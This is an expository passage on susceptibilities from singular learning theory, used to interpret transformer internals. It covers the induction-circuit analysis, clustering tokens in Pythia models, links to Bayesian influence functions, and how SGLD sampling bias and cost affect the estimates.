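These values determine the susceptibility to every other probe distribution. The loss on q′ is the average of ℓ(x,y) over tokens drawn from q′, and a covariance is linear in each of its arguments. So if we average χ(x,y) over q′, the average passes inside the covariance and turns ℓ(x,y) − L into ΔL, which gives

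average of χ(x,y) over q′ = −Cov[φ, ΔL] = χ

In the worked example, A and B can stand for two tokens, with susceptibilities −1/400 and +1/400. A probe distribution q′ that is three quarters A and one quarter B has a susceptibility equal to their weighted average, −1/800. If q′ is the training distribution, the average is zero because the data have not shifted.

*Structural Inference* tests this rule on the two-layer transformer with 16 attention heads. For every head and about 13 kinds of text, Baker, Wang and their coauthors computed the susceptibility both directly and as an average over tokens. The two were closely correlated (0.958). The direct version used a probe distribution that was one tenth new text, so the token averages should be ten times as large. The fitted slope was 9.79.

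A token's value also depends on its context. In discussions from the technology forum Hacker News, the values of the slash for head 1:7 formed two separate clusters. They were typically positive when the slash was part of a web address and negative in constructions such as "saving/committing".

Comparing the sizes of susceptibilities requires more care. A probe distribution that differs more from the training data generally produces a larger ΔL, and doubling ΔL doubles the susceptibility. *Structural Inference* therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from differences in magnitude between probe distributions. It is safer to compare how different parts of the network respond to the same probe distribution.

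### Which terms of the loss matter

The worked example gave a response to a change in curvature and none to a change in slope. Elliott and Murfet derive the general rule for a loss whose minimum is curved in every direction. With one weight x, near the minimum, write

- L ≈ (k/2)·x² + (α/6)·x³
- ΔL ≈ s·x + (m/2)·x²

where k is the curvature of the loss, α measures its asymmetry, and s and m are the slope and curvature of the change in loss. When nβ is large, their result for the observable L reduces to

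χ ≈ (s·α/k² − m/k) / (2·(nβ)²)

The second term is the response to curvature. For the weight a in the example, k = 2, m = 1 and s = 0, which again gives −1/400. The first term is the response to slope, which is zero unless the loss has a cubic part. When α is positive, the loss rises faster to the right of the minimum than to the left, so the posterior extends further left and its mean lies left of the minimum. Shifting the minimum then changes the average loss in proportion to h, whereas with a symmetric loss the effects on the two sides cancel. If the example's loss had an extra term of 0.1a³ near the minimum, the linear change c·a would have a susceptibility of about 0.00075c instead of zero.

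If an observable has a nonzero slope at the trained weights, its largest response is of order 1/nβ and depends only on slopes and the curvature of the loss. The excess loss has no slope at its minimum, so this response vanishes, leaving the terms of order 1/(nβ)², including the cubic one. Elliott and Murfet give this as a reason for using the loss as the observable. With many weights, the flattest directions contribute most, since the posterior spreads furthest along them.

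They go further and call the structured susceptibilities in *Structural Inference* direct evidence of the cubic terms, arguing that the curvature term carries no information about structure because it averages to zero over the training data. But a term that averages to zero can still differ systematically between tokens. In the example, A and B have opposite susceptibilities even though the loss has no cubic term. A real network very likely has cubic terms, but a pattern in the susceptibilities doesn't establish them, because differences in curvature could also produce a pattern.

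The approximation also divides by the curvature k, so it fails in the unused directions of a neural network, where k is zero. The covariance is still well defined there, and Watanabe's theory replaces the expansion. The response then depends on how the loss rises away from the whole set of minima, rather than on a few derivatives at one point.

### Influence functions

Statisticians have long asked a similar question about single training examples: how would a fitted model change if one example counted slightly more? The classical answer is the influence function. Raising the weight of example i moves the minimum of the total loss a little, and the influence function gives the resulting rate of change of an observable φ:

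influence = −(gradient of φ) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on example i)

H is the Hessian of the total loss. The last factor is the push from the example, H⁻¹ converts this push into a displacement of the minimum, and the first factor converts the displacement into a change in φ. In the linear case above, the push is c and the curvature is 2, so the minimum moves at a rate of −c/2, matching the direct calculation.

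However, H⁻¹ exists only if the loss is curved in every direction. Kreer, Wu and colleagues note in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) that neural networks don't meet this condition. In practice, people add a constant to the diagonal of H to make it invertible, and they approximate the result because H is far too large to compute. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, builds a simplified version of H layer by layer.

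Kreer and colleagues replace the value of φ at the minimum with its average over the local posterior. The same proof as above then gives −Cov[φ, ℓᵢ], where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. They call this the Bayesian influence function. When H is invertible, it agrees with the classical function to leading order. The pull toward the trained weights plays the same role as the constant on the diagonal. Usually φ is the loss on a second example, so the function measures whether the two losses rise and fall together as the weights vary. In Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, they found strong correlations between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three".

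Up to a constant factor, a per-token susceptibility is a Bayesian influence function with L subtracted from the token's loss. The subtraction accounts for the fact that increasing one token's share of the data reduces the share of the rest. It adds the same amount, Cov[φ, L], to every token's value, so it never changes their order. Both *Structural Inference* and Hitchcock and colleagues describe Bayesian influence functions as a special case of susceptibilities.

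This connection matters because Kreer and colleagues tested their predictions by retraining. They trained a small image classifier many times on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labeled pictures, and correlated the resulting losses with the predicted ones. The Bayesian version did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on smaller datasets and slightly worse, within the margin of error, on larger ones. Both beat two simpler methods. But when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, the Bayesian version did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights of language models. At the largest sizes they tried, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but they did not check its predictions there because retraining would have taken too much compute. The evidence that posterior covariances predict the effects of retraining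 is good for small image models and weaker for language models. It also concerns losses on examples, whereas most work on the internals of language models uses a different observable.

### Observables for single components

To study one attention head, a researcher needs an observable that belongs to that head. *Structural Inference* uses the excess loss when only the head's weights have moved. With v for the weights of a component C, u for all the others and u₀ for their trained values, as before, the component observable is

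φ_C(w) = δ(u − u₀)·[L(w) − L(w₀)]

Here δ is the Dirac delta, which is zero unless u = u₀ and reduces an integral over all the weights to an integral over v. The average of φ_C is therefore the average excess loss over the restricted posterior, in which only v varies, times the density of the full posterior at u = u₀. This density is the same for every token, so researchers drop it instead of computing it, and later rescale each component's values by their standard deviation, as Elliott and Murfet explain. Without such rescaling, the sizes of the values for two heads are not comparable.

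Multiplying the restricted average by nβ gives the estimate of the component-restricted LLC, which is why *Structural Inference* links the susceptibility to that coefficient's rate of change. The link is exact only if the loss inside the observable changes along with the data. In practice the observable keeps the original loss L, and then the two quantities differ. If the component is the whole network, so that there is no delta to deal with, the rate of change of the estimated LLC is

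(nβ)²·χ + nβ·(⟨ΔL⟩ − ΔL(w₀))

In the worked example the first term is 100 × (−1/400) = −1/4 and the second is 10 × 1/40 = 1/4, so they cancel. The LLC is 1 for every mixture of A and B, because both weights always have a quadratic effect, yet the susceptibility is not zero. A nonzero susceptibility shows that the posterior would change in a way that alters the average of the original loss, which can happen even if the complexity of the network stays the same.

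### Reading the sign

In *Structural Inference*, the sign of a per-token susceptibility shows whether a head expresses or suppresses a continuation. Suppose we perturb the head's weights slightly and at random. If the perturbations that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on a certain token, the head was presumably helping to predict that token. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, and the head expresses the continuation. If they tend to lower the loss on the token instead, the head was working against it, for example by favoring a different token. The susceptibility is then positive, and the head suppresses the continuation.

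This interpretation is relative to the average token, because the formula subtracts L. In the worked example, if the component is both weights together, the covariance of L with the loss on A is 5/400, its covariance with the loss on B is 3/400, and its variance is 4/400. Disturbing the weights thus tends to hurt predictions on both kinds of data. B still has a positive susceptibility, 4/400 − 3/400, because the weights support it less than average. A token on which a component has no effect would also have a positive susceptibility. *Structural Inference* subtracts each head's average over all tokens before its main analysis, but zero still means "average" afterward, so the problem remains. A negative value is therefore fairly direct evidence of support, while a positive one may indicate suppression or just weak support.

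A change in the susceptibility's sign during training can be informative. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer to predict how particles in a box move over a short time, and considered a shift in the data toward states with stronger collision forces. Their observable was the loss with only the attention heads free to vary. Its susceptibility was positive early in training, so a shift toward collisions would have raised the average loss. It turned negative at about the time the error on colliding particles began to drop rapidly. The susceptibility for the whole network showed no such change.

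### Restricted and unrestricted samples

The delta in the component observable has a further consequence. Write K for the excess loss L(w) − L(w₀), ⟨·⟩_C for an average in which only the component's weights vary, and ⟨·⟩ for an average in which all the weights vary. After dropping the uncomputed density, the susceptibility of a component is

χ_C = −⟨K·ΔL⟩_C + ⟨K⟩_C·⟨ΔL⟩

The average of ΔL in the last term is over the full posterior because it comes from differentiating Z(h), an integral over all the weights that contains no delta function. The estimator therefore needs one SGLD run for each component, with the other weights held fixed, and one more with every weight free.

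Splitting the first average into a covariance and a product shows what the mixture of samples does:

χ_C = −Cov_C[K, ΔL] − ⟨K⟩_C·⟨ΔL⟩_C + ⟨K⟩_C·⟨ΔL⟩

The first term is an ordinary covariance within the restricted posterior, and it is the term that the account of expression and suppression describes. The other two terms cancel when the restricted and full averages of ΔL are equal, which they generally are not. In the worked example, with a and b as separate components and A as the probe distribution, the terms are as follows.

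| Component | −Cov_C[K, ΔL] | −⟨K⟩_C·⟨ΔL⟩_C | ⟨K⟩_C·⟨ΔL⟩ | χ_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1/400 | −1/800 | +1/800 | −1/400 |
| b | 0 | 0 | +1/800 | +1/800 |

The component b has a positive susceptibility even though it has no effect on ΔL, which is ½a². This follows from the definition of susceptibility and is not an estimation error. More data of kind A concentrates the posterior around a = 0. The observable for b counts weight settings exactly there, so the observable's average rises. This does not mean that b suppresses anything about A.

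For per-token susceptibilities, the last term is ⟨K⟩_C times the full-posterior average of ℓ(x,y) − L. That average depends on the token but not on the component, so the term has the same pattern over tokens for every head, scaled by the head's own ⟨K⟩_C, which is its estimated LLC divided by nβ. The token's loss at the trained weights cancels against the middle term, leaving how much more than average the token's loss rises when the whole network is perturbed. This shared pattern raises the susceptibilities of all heads on tokens whose loss rises more than average.

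The size of this effect depends on how much further the losses move when all the weights vary than when only one head's weights do. In a network with many components the difference could be large, and the shared term could then outweigh the terms specific to a head. Subtracting each head's mean and dividing by its standard deviation doesn't remove the shared pattern, because each head is rescaled separately. Elliott and Murfet describe a later procedure that also subtracts, for each token, the average over all the components, which removes what the rescaled heads share. In a response matrix, which records these values for each token and head, some similarity between heads therefore comes from the formula itself, and the differences between heads are more informative about what each one does.

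## Circuits and data patterns found from susceptibilities

Each per-token susceptibility is a value for one head and one token in its context, so even a small model and a modest sample of text give millions of values. *Structural Inference* collects them in a response matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each head, and looks for patterns across the matrix. Heads with similar columns respond similarly to the data and may belong to the same circuit. Tokens with similar rows produce similar responses across the heads, so the model may be predicting them in similar ways.

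### The response matrix

The rows can also stand for whole datasets, but positive and negative token values can cancel in a dataset's average. On web pages from Common Crawl, the positive values of head 0:0 summed to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000, so the head's susceptibility to the dataset was close to zero even though it responded strongly to individual tokens. Token values can also show where a difference between heads comes from. Head 0:1 responded much more negatively than 0:0 to code from GitHub, and spaces accounted for more than a quarter of the gap between their negative totals. Code contains many spaces, and the average value for a space was 27% larger in magnitude for 0:1.

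Before analyzing the matrix, researchers standardize each column to mean zero and standard deviation one, so that the heads with the largest values don't dominate. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which approximates the standardized value for token i and head j by a sum of products:

zᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢ·vⱼ + bᵢ·wⱼ + …

The first principal component is the product of a loading vⱼ for each head and a score aᵢ for each token. PCA chooses these to account for as much of the variance in the matrix as a single product can. The second component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible, but its loadings wⱼ must be perpendicular to the first, so the products vⱼ·wⱼ sum to zero over the heads. Each component pairs structure in the model, described by the loadings, with a pattern in the data, described by the scores. Wang and Murfet later used the matrix in the opposite direction,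 to choose changes to the training data.

Suppose a layer had only two heads, whose standardized values had a correlation of 0.9. The first principal component would be their sum, which would account for 95% of the variance. The second would be their difference, so everything that distinguishes the two heads would be in the remaining 5%.

### The induction circuit in a two-layer transformer

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and their coauthors built the matrix for the same small transformer that earlier studies had examined head by head. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of about 13 datasets and analyzed the two layers separately, so each matrix had eight columns. To interpret a principal component, they took the tokens with the largest positive and negative scores and counted how many fit each of six patterns: word starts, word parts, word endings, spacing, closing brackets and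 induction patterns. A repeated pair counted as an induction pattern only if its second token followed the first at most 5% of the time in general, which excluded common phrases.

| Principal component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Interpretation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word segmentation |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
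| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching, in part |

The first principal component has about the same loading on every head. Its scores are mostly positive for word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets, and mostly negative for word starts and spaces. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to divide the stream of tokens into words.

The second principal component has word endings at one end and induction patterns at the other. Its loadings are positive on heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0 and on 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1, and negative on all the rest. The five heads with positive loadings are the previous-token heads, the current-token head and the induction heads. PCA was given no information about what the heads do, and a random choice of three heads in layer 0 and two in layer 1 would have a 1 in 1,568 chance of picking these five. In three more training runs,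 different heads had these roles, and the component again separated them from the rest. In the second run, for example, the only induction head was 1:0.

This is strong evidence that the matrix contains information about the circuit. However, recognizing the five heads as a circuit still required earlier work, and the usual description of induction doesn't include a current-token head. The paper counts the current-token head, 0:5, as part of the circuit, which is reasonable because the current-token head was in the group in all four runs.

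The paper also concludes that the circuit expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them. The loadings alone can't establish this. Because the first principal component is uniform, the loadings of the second must add up to roughly zero, so some heads will have negative loadings whatever they do. The original values are more informative. On patent texts, the values for induction patterns shift upward, toward suppression, in the layer 1 multigram heads, but they also shift upward, by less, in induction head 1:6. It is safer to conclude that the circuit supports induction patterns more than the other heads do.

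Baker, Wang and their coauthors checked the stability of these results in two ways. When they redrew the 20,000 tokens ten times, the loadings hardly changed. They also ran PCA on a different matrix, made up of each head's susceptibility to whole datasets at 29 points in training. This again separated the multigram heads of layer 1 from the induction heads, but the circuit no longer appeared as one group. Head 0:1 stood out in the second principal component, and 0:5 and the induction heads had opposite signs in the third.

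According to the paper, the third principal component of the original matrices has a less clear connection to a known mechanism than the one for induction. Closing brackets are prominent at its negative end, and the five heads with positive loadings include 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, which ablation had linked to closing brackets. They also include 1:4, whose role is unclear. That head seems to specialize in verbs with particles and in patterns such as the slashes of a web address, which could generously be regarded as a kind of bracketing.

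### Why the first principal component is so large

The principal component that identifies the circuit carries less than 2% of the variance in layer 0 and less than 0.5% in layer 1. It can still be important despite this small share, as the two-head example shows. Once the uniform response is removed, the component accounts for 39% of the remaining variance in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1, making it the largest difference between heads in each layer. A small share does make the result more vulnerable to estimation errors, but unrelated errors would be unlikely to pick out the right heads in four separately trained models.

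If every pair of the eight heads in a layer had the same correlation r, the first principal component would explain (1 + 7r)/8 of the variance. The reported shares of variance correspond to an r of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. The heads therefore rank the tokens in nearly the same order, even though some complete repeated phrases and others close brackets.

Part of this agreement may come from the formula. The shared term from the previous section has the same pattern over tokens for every head, apart from a scale factor that standardization removes. Suppose each value is the sum of the shared term and a head-specific term, and the head-specific terms are unrelated to one another. The first principal component would then explain 95% of the variance if the shared term varied about four times as much as the head-specific ones, and 99% if it varied ten times as much. So the shared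 term could by itself produce a uniform first principal component. This is an inference from the formula, not a measurement of the term's size.

It would also suggest another explanation for the scores. The shared term is high for tokens whose loss rises more than average when the whole network is perturbed. A model can often predict word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets confidently from the context, so its loss has more room to rise on these tokens than on the first token of a new word. The first principal component may therefore rank tokens by how easily a perturbation worsens the model's predictions of them. Word segmentation would still affect the ranking, but the heads would not need to share a mechanism for it.

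### How the patterns form during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) computed the matrix for the same transformer at several points in training. The title refers to how biologists study an organism's development by mapping its cells according to gene activity. Here tokens correspond to cells, and a token's susceptibilities correspond to the activity of a cell's genes.

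The paper combines both layers in one matrix with 16 columns and maps its rows with UMAP, which places points in two or three dimensions so that close neighbors stay close. UMAP distorts large distances and evens out differences in density, so Wang and colleagues varied its main setting over a wide range and ignored anything that did not appear in every version.

The map is long and thin at the end of training because the first principal component still accounts for 95.19% of the variance, down from 98.81% at step 900. At step 900 the model had learned little more than which token tends to follow which, and tokens of different kinds were still mixed on the map. The uniform response was therefore strongest before the tokens had separated into word starts and word endings. This makes it harder to attribute the size of the first principal component to word segmentation, and is consistent with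 much of it coming from the formula.

The map changed most clearly between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads formed. Induction patterns moved away from other tokens along the second principal component, and the body became thicker. Among induction patterns, the share of the variance along that component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Their average susceptibility was slightly negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly until shortly before step 10,000, when it began to rise quickly. This timing agrees with earlier measurements of the same model, which found that the connections between the previous-token and induction heads strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, while most of the improvement in completing repeated text came in the fourth stage.

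The combined matrix shows the circuit less clearly than the separate matrices for each layer. Its second principal component mainly contrasts the two layers, with mostly positive loadings in layer 0 and mostly negative loadings in layer 1. The circuit is still visible within each layer, where the loadings are largest on the previous-token and current-token heads in layer 0 and least negative on the induction heads in layer 1. Dividing the heads cleanly into groups of five and eleven requires analyzing the layers separately.

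Wang and colleagues also found a structure that nobody had described in this model. By step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens (spaces, tabs and line breaks) had separated from the rest of the map. It later rejoined the main body of the map as a protrusion, which they call the spacing fin. Tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, and those farther out tend to follow longer runs of them, sometimes hundreds of tokens long. The researchers suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, perhaps spread over many heads, but they have no explanation for how it works.

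The fin shows that the responses vary with the length of the run. Counting could explain this, but the model's growing confidence that another space is coming might produce a similar gradient. The fin disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, which suggests that it depends on smaller ones. Its prominence probably also depends on the tokenizer, which often treats each space as a separate token. All four training runs developed a fin, but the spacing tokens separated from the body beforehand in only two.

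### Modes of the data distribution

The six patterns in these studies are categories that researchers chose in advance. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) instead describes patterns mathematically, as modes that depend only on the text. The modes come from a table with a column for every possible context and a row for every possible next token, where each entry is the probability of that token after that context. The singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens and has a number for its strength.

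The toy example has three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first, a line break always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If both are equally likely after the third, there are two modes. The shared mode weights all three contexts equally and both continuations equally. The contrast mode has positive weight on the first context and the capitalized word, negative weight on the second context and the line break, and no weight on the third context.

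For a context x and a next token y, the propensity s_αβ(x,y) is the weight of x in mode α times the weight of y in mode β. If χ(x,y) now stands for a whole row of the response matrix, with one susceptibility per head, then

χ(x,y) = Σ s_αβ(x,y)·χ_αβ − χ̄

The sum runs over all pairs of modes. The vector χ_αβ contains the heads' responses to one pair of modes, and χ̄ is a constant vector that makes the average row zero. The propensities depend only on the text, while the responses depend on the model.

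Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar propensities, so the formula gives them similar rows. When many tokens share a strong mode to which the model responds, their rows should form a cluster. Under the formula, tokens with different propensities can also cluster together if they differ only in a mode to which the model does not respond. Gordon and colleagues compare this with spectroscopy, in which chemists infer a molecule's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs.

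The formula is a change of coordinates, so it holds for any model, including an untrained one. It does not guarantee clusters, which exist only if a few modes dominate for each token. Nobody can check this condition for real text, because finding the modes would require knowing the true probability of every token after every context. *Structural Inference* uses the same idea to justify PCA. It writes the response matrix as a product of two unknown matrices, one linking the data to the modes and one linking the modes to the heads. PCA can recover at best some mixture of the modes, because many pairs of matrices have the same product.

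The toy example also complicates Gordon and colleagues' expectation that the matched terms, in which α and β are the same mode, dominate when a token follows its context for a clear reason. The propensities are as follows, with the mode of the context named first.

| Context and next token | Shared, shared | Contrast, contrast | Shared, contrast | Contrast, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First context, capitalized word | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
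| Second context, line break | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| Third context, capitalized word | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Third context, line break | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |

The first two rows, which are the cases with a clear reason, have identical matched values, so only the mixed terms distinguish them. In the real model, Gordon and colleagues find capitalized words and line breaks after full stops in separate clusters. If the formula is to explain this separation, the mixed terms must matter too, and a cluster will not always correspond to one mode.

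### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues looked for clusters in a real language model, Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, which gave a matrix of 780,000 rows and 32 columns. After standardizing the columns, they subtracted each token's average over the columns. This removes the response common to all the components and most of the shared term in the estimator. The first principal component carries 71% of the variance in this model, so it would otherwise have dominated the distances between tokens.

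They then built a graph in which each token has links to its 45 nearest neighbors, with stronger links to closer ones. A good cluster is a set of tokens with strong links to one another and weak links to the rest. Its conductance measures this:

conductance = (total strength of links leaving the set) / (total strength of all links of its members)

The denominator of the conductance is the total link strength of the set's members or of the nonmembers, whichever is smaller. A link between two members counts twice in the members' total, once for each member. If the members' links have a total strength of 100 and the links leading outside the set have a total strength of 10, the conductance is 0.1. A small random set has a conductance near 1 because almost all its links lead outside it.

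There are too many possible sets to check them all, so the algorithm starts from one random token and simulates a walk along the links that occasionally jumps back to the start. It ranks tokens by how often the walk visits them. Among the sets made up of the top-ranked tokens, it picks the one with the lowest conductance. If that set includes almost everything the walk reached, the starting token was probably in the dense middle of the data, so the algorithm sets those tokens aside. If the set has fewer than 20 tokens, it sets aside only the starting token. Otherwise it records the set as a cluster. It repeats these steps until it has processed all but 0.1% of the tokens.

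The result was 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each. They cover at most about 498,000 tokens, so more than a third of the sample belongs to no cluster.

Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk is in one cluster when it means multiplication and in another when it marks italics. Opening parentheses are in different clusters in "f(x)" and in a list of options such as "(a)". The token "00" is in one cluster when it gives the minutes in a time and in another when it is a value in hexadecimal code. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the letters h, u, y, o and w as variables after a multiplication sign.

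Several clusters also correspond to successive parts of a larger structure. HTML, the code of web pages, has clusters for the opening bracket of a tag, the tag's name, its attributes, and the start, name and end of the closing tag. Most of the clusters concern grammar, notation and formatting. Even the ones that Gordon and colleagues call higher-level are fairly simple, such as adverbs like "however" and "therefore" at the start of a sentence.

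### Testing the labels and the clusters

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a description of each cluster, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the descriptions by hand. They give detailed ratings for only 12 of the 510 clusters, based on 30 random examples from each. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the examples fitted the description, and only one cluster fell below 75%. The 12 were the clusters used to illustrate the paper. Some were chosen at random, and all of those scored above 90%, but others were chosen as examples of a particular kind of pattern. The ratings are encouraging for the clusters checked, but they are weak evidence that all 510 are interpretable, especially without ratings of comparison groups, such as tokens that share only their spelling.

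The next comparison used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often find that a feature is active on a recognizable kind of text. No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used those for three layers of the larger Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer.

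For each cluster, they took up to 30 examples and looked at a window of about 60 tokens around the predicted one. A feature counted as active if its value at the predicted token was at least 0.1 and in roughly the top tenth of its values in the window. A feature matched the cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. To check that the matching features weren't active everywhere, they applied the same test to examples from 20 other random clusters. Most of the features were active in fewer than 5% of those examples.

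This baseline shows that the features are selective, but not how often a match would occur by chance. The search covered almost 100,000 features, and a feature that is active on the word "the" will match any cluster consisting of that word. One feature matches three clusters of "the", which differ only in whether the word follows "that", "to" or a line break. Another matches the variable v in mathematics problems, a formatting command in scientific papers and part of Enron email addresses. A low rate in other clusters doesn't rule out such cases, because three clusters out of 510 hardly affect the average. Applying the rule to groups of tokens that share only the next token would better show how much the match rate means.

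Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the clusters persist in larger models. They computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five other Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, and built a new graph for each. The clusters from Pythia-14M had conductances well below 1 in all of them, while random sets had conductances near 1, so the clusters are not peculiar to the smallest model. But the models were all trained on the same text, and random sets are a weak baseline because tokens with the same spelling and similar neighbors would probably stay close under many measures.

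When Gordon and colleagues ran the clustering algorithm directly on the larger models, it found fewer clusters than in Pythia-14M, between 241 and 358, and most of the patterns had already appeared in the smaller model. They suggest several possible reasons why the number fell even though the models are better, including that more weights are harder to sample and that distances are noisier in a matrix with more columns. Larger models may also respond to more modes at once, which could blur the clusters. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

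### What a cluster shows about the model

The losses on tokens in a cluster vary with the loss of each component in a similar way. The model may predict these tokens with the same mechanism, or they may be so alike that any reasonable language model would treat them alike. One cluster consists of "States" after "United", which a simple count of word pairs would also find. Even the separation of opening and closing quotation marks, one of the better examples, could come from the neighboring characters, since an opening mark usually follows a space and a closing mark usually doesn't.

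As a control, Gordon and colleagues replaced the local posterior with plain random noise around the trained weights, so that the samples no longer favored settings with low loss, and repeated the analysis. The columns became more alike, with 87% of the variance in the first principal component. The algorithm found only 288 clusters, averaging 567 tokens each and together covering about a fifth of the sample. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer had clusters of their own, and opening and closing HTML tags were harder to tell apart.

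The control shows that the shape of the loss around the trained weights affects the clusters, and that sampling from the posterior captures more distinctions than adding noise does. It doesn't separate the model's effect on the clusters from the text's, because the noisy version still uses the trained model's losses on every token. A more direct test would be to cluster the same tokens by their spelling and neighbors alone, or by the susceptibilities of an untrained network.

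The embryology study comes closer, because it follows one model through training. Wang and colleagues saw induction patterns separate from the other tokens during the period when other measurements show the induction heads forming. Since the kinds of text stayed the same, this change must come from the model. The study establishes the connection for induction, whose mechanism researchers already knew, but not for each of the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, which Gordon and colleagues examined at only one point in training.

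*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from finite automata, simple machines whose internal structure is known exactly. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a few states. The researchers collected 38,019 automata that correctly decide whether each string in a test set contains an A or a 0. Some of these automata use one intermediate state only for strings they will accept and another only for strings they will reject, while in others accepted and rejected strings pass through the same states.

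Snikkers and colleagues compute susceptibilities by replacing each rule of a machine, such as "on reading A, go to state 1", with a probability distribution over possible next states. Each machine has its own response matrix, with test strings on one side and rules on the other. In a map of these matrices, the machines that keep the two kinds of strings apart form a large, separate cluster. The paper also proves that in certain blocks of these machines' matrices, every row is a combination of the same two rows. Among the machines in the experiment, only those that keep the strings apart had this property.

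All these machines received the same strings and gave the same answers, so neither the data nor the behavior on the test strings can explain the difference. Susceptibilities can therefore carry information about how a system computes its answers. However, each point on the map of automata is a whole machine, while each point in Pythia-14M's matrix is a token, and tokens differ in their text as well as in how the model processes them.

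## How the quantities are sampled, and what the sampling leaves uncertain

Every coefficient and susceptibility described so far is an average over the local posterior, and nobody can compute such an average exactly for a real network. Researchers instead estimate it by simulating a chain of weight settings near the trained ones and averaging over the settings the chain visits. The results depend on the chain's step size, its length and the strength of its pull toward the trained weights, all of which researchers have to choose.

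### The SGLD update

Elliott and Murfet write one step of SGLD, for the weights v of a component, as

v(next) = v − (ε/2)·[ nβ·∇L_m(v) + γ·(v − v₀) ] + noise

Here ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m texts, so the first term in the brackets moves the weights toward lower loss. The second term pulls each weight back toward its trained value. The noise is drawn separately for each weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance ε. Without the noise, the chain would be a form of gradient descent and would settle near a minimum instead of continuing to move. If the steps are small enough, the share of time the chain spends in each region is about equal to that region's probability under the local posterior.

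For the two-layer transformer with three million weights, *Structural Inference* uses four chains with a step size ε of 0.001, a pull γ of 300 and an nβ of 30. Susceptibilities to whole datasets use 200 draws (recorded weight settings) per chain and batches of 64 texts, and per-token susceptibilities use 100 draws and batches of 16.

Ordinary Bayesian updating on N tokens multiplies the probability of a weight setting by exp(−N·L), where L is the average loss per token. An nβ of 30 therefore gives the loss as much influence as 30 tokens of evidence. The pull toward the trained values influences most weights much more than the loss does. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its sampled values spread around its trained value with a standard deviation of about 1/√300, or 0.058.

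The chain reproduces the local posterior exactly only as the step size goes to zero. Suppose the excess loss along one weight is ½k·v², and let a = nβ·k + γ. The local posterior has variance 1/a, but the update makes the chain settle at the larger variance 1/(a·(1 − εa/4)). With the settings above and an exact gradient, the weight contributes the following amounts to the LLC estimate.

| Curvature k | Contribution under the local posterior | Contribution from the chain |
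|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 2.6 |

No single weight with a quadratic loss should contribute more than 0.5 to the learning coefficient. At curvatures above about 123, the chain would swing more and more widely. Researchers would notice that because the loss would soar, but an overestimate of 10% or 20% would not make the loss soar, so they could miss it.

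Successive draws are also correlated, because with these settings each step removes only 15% of a flat weight's displacement. A quadratic loss depends on the squared displacement, which has a correlation of 0.72 from one step to the next. If the researchers recorded every step, 100 draws would be equivalent to about 16 independent ones for a nearly flat weight, and four chains of 100 draws to about 64. Two unrelated losses would then often show a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction by chance.

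All the tokens share the same draws, so a sampling error in the chain can cause correlated errors across thousands of rows of the response matrix. *Structural Inference* checked the stability of its principal components by redrawing the tokens, but this does not test for such errors if the chains stay the same. The induction circuit's appearance in four separately trained models, each with its own chains, is more reassuring. Small patterns in the matrix are most vulnerable to these errors, which become a practical problem when researchers invert the matrix to choose training data.

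### Cost

*Structural Inference* estimates the cost of analyzing one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) as

cost ≈ m·C·(T + k·F)

where m is the number of components, C the number of SGLD samples, T the cost of a training step, k the number of probe datasets and F the cost of running the model once without updating it. A training step usually costs about three times as much as F. With 13 datasets, T + kF is then about 16F, so most of the computation goes into evaluating losses rather than moving the weights.

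For the small transformer, computing the dataset susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints took ten A100 GPUs about 20 hours each. Computing the per-token values for a single checkpoint took 16 A100s 50 hours each. The researchers also computed susceptibilities for all 384 attention heads in each of two larger models. One checkpoint cost around $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, so the cost rose two and a half times for a model with more than three times as many weights. The researchers expect no practical obstacle to reaching ten billion weights, and preliminary work suggests that a subset of the heads may be enough.

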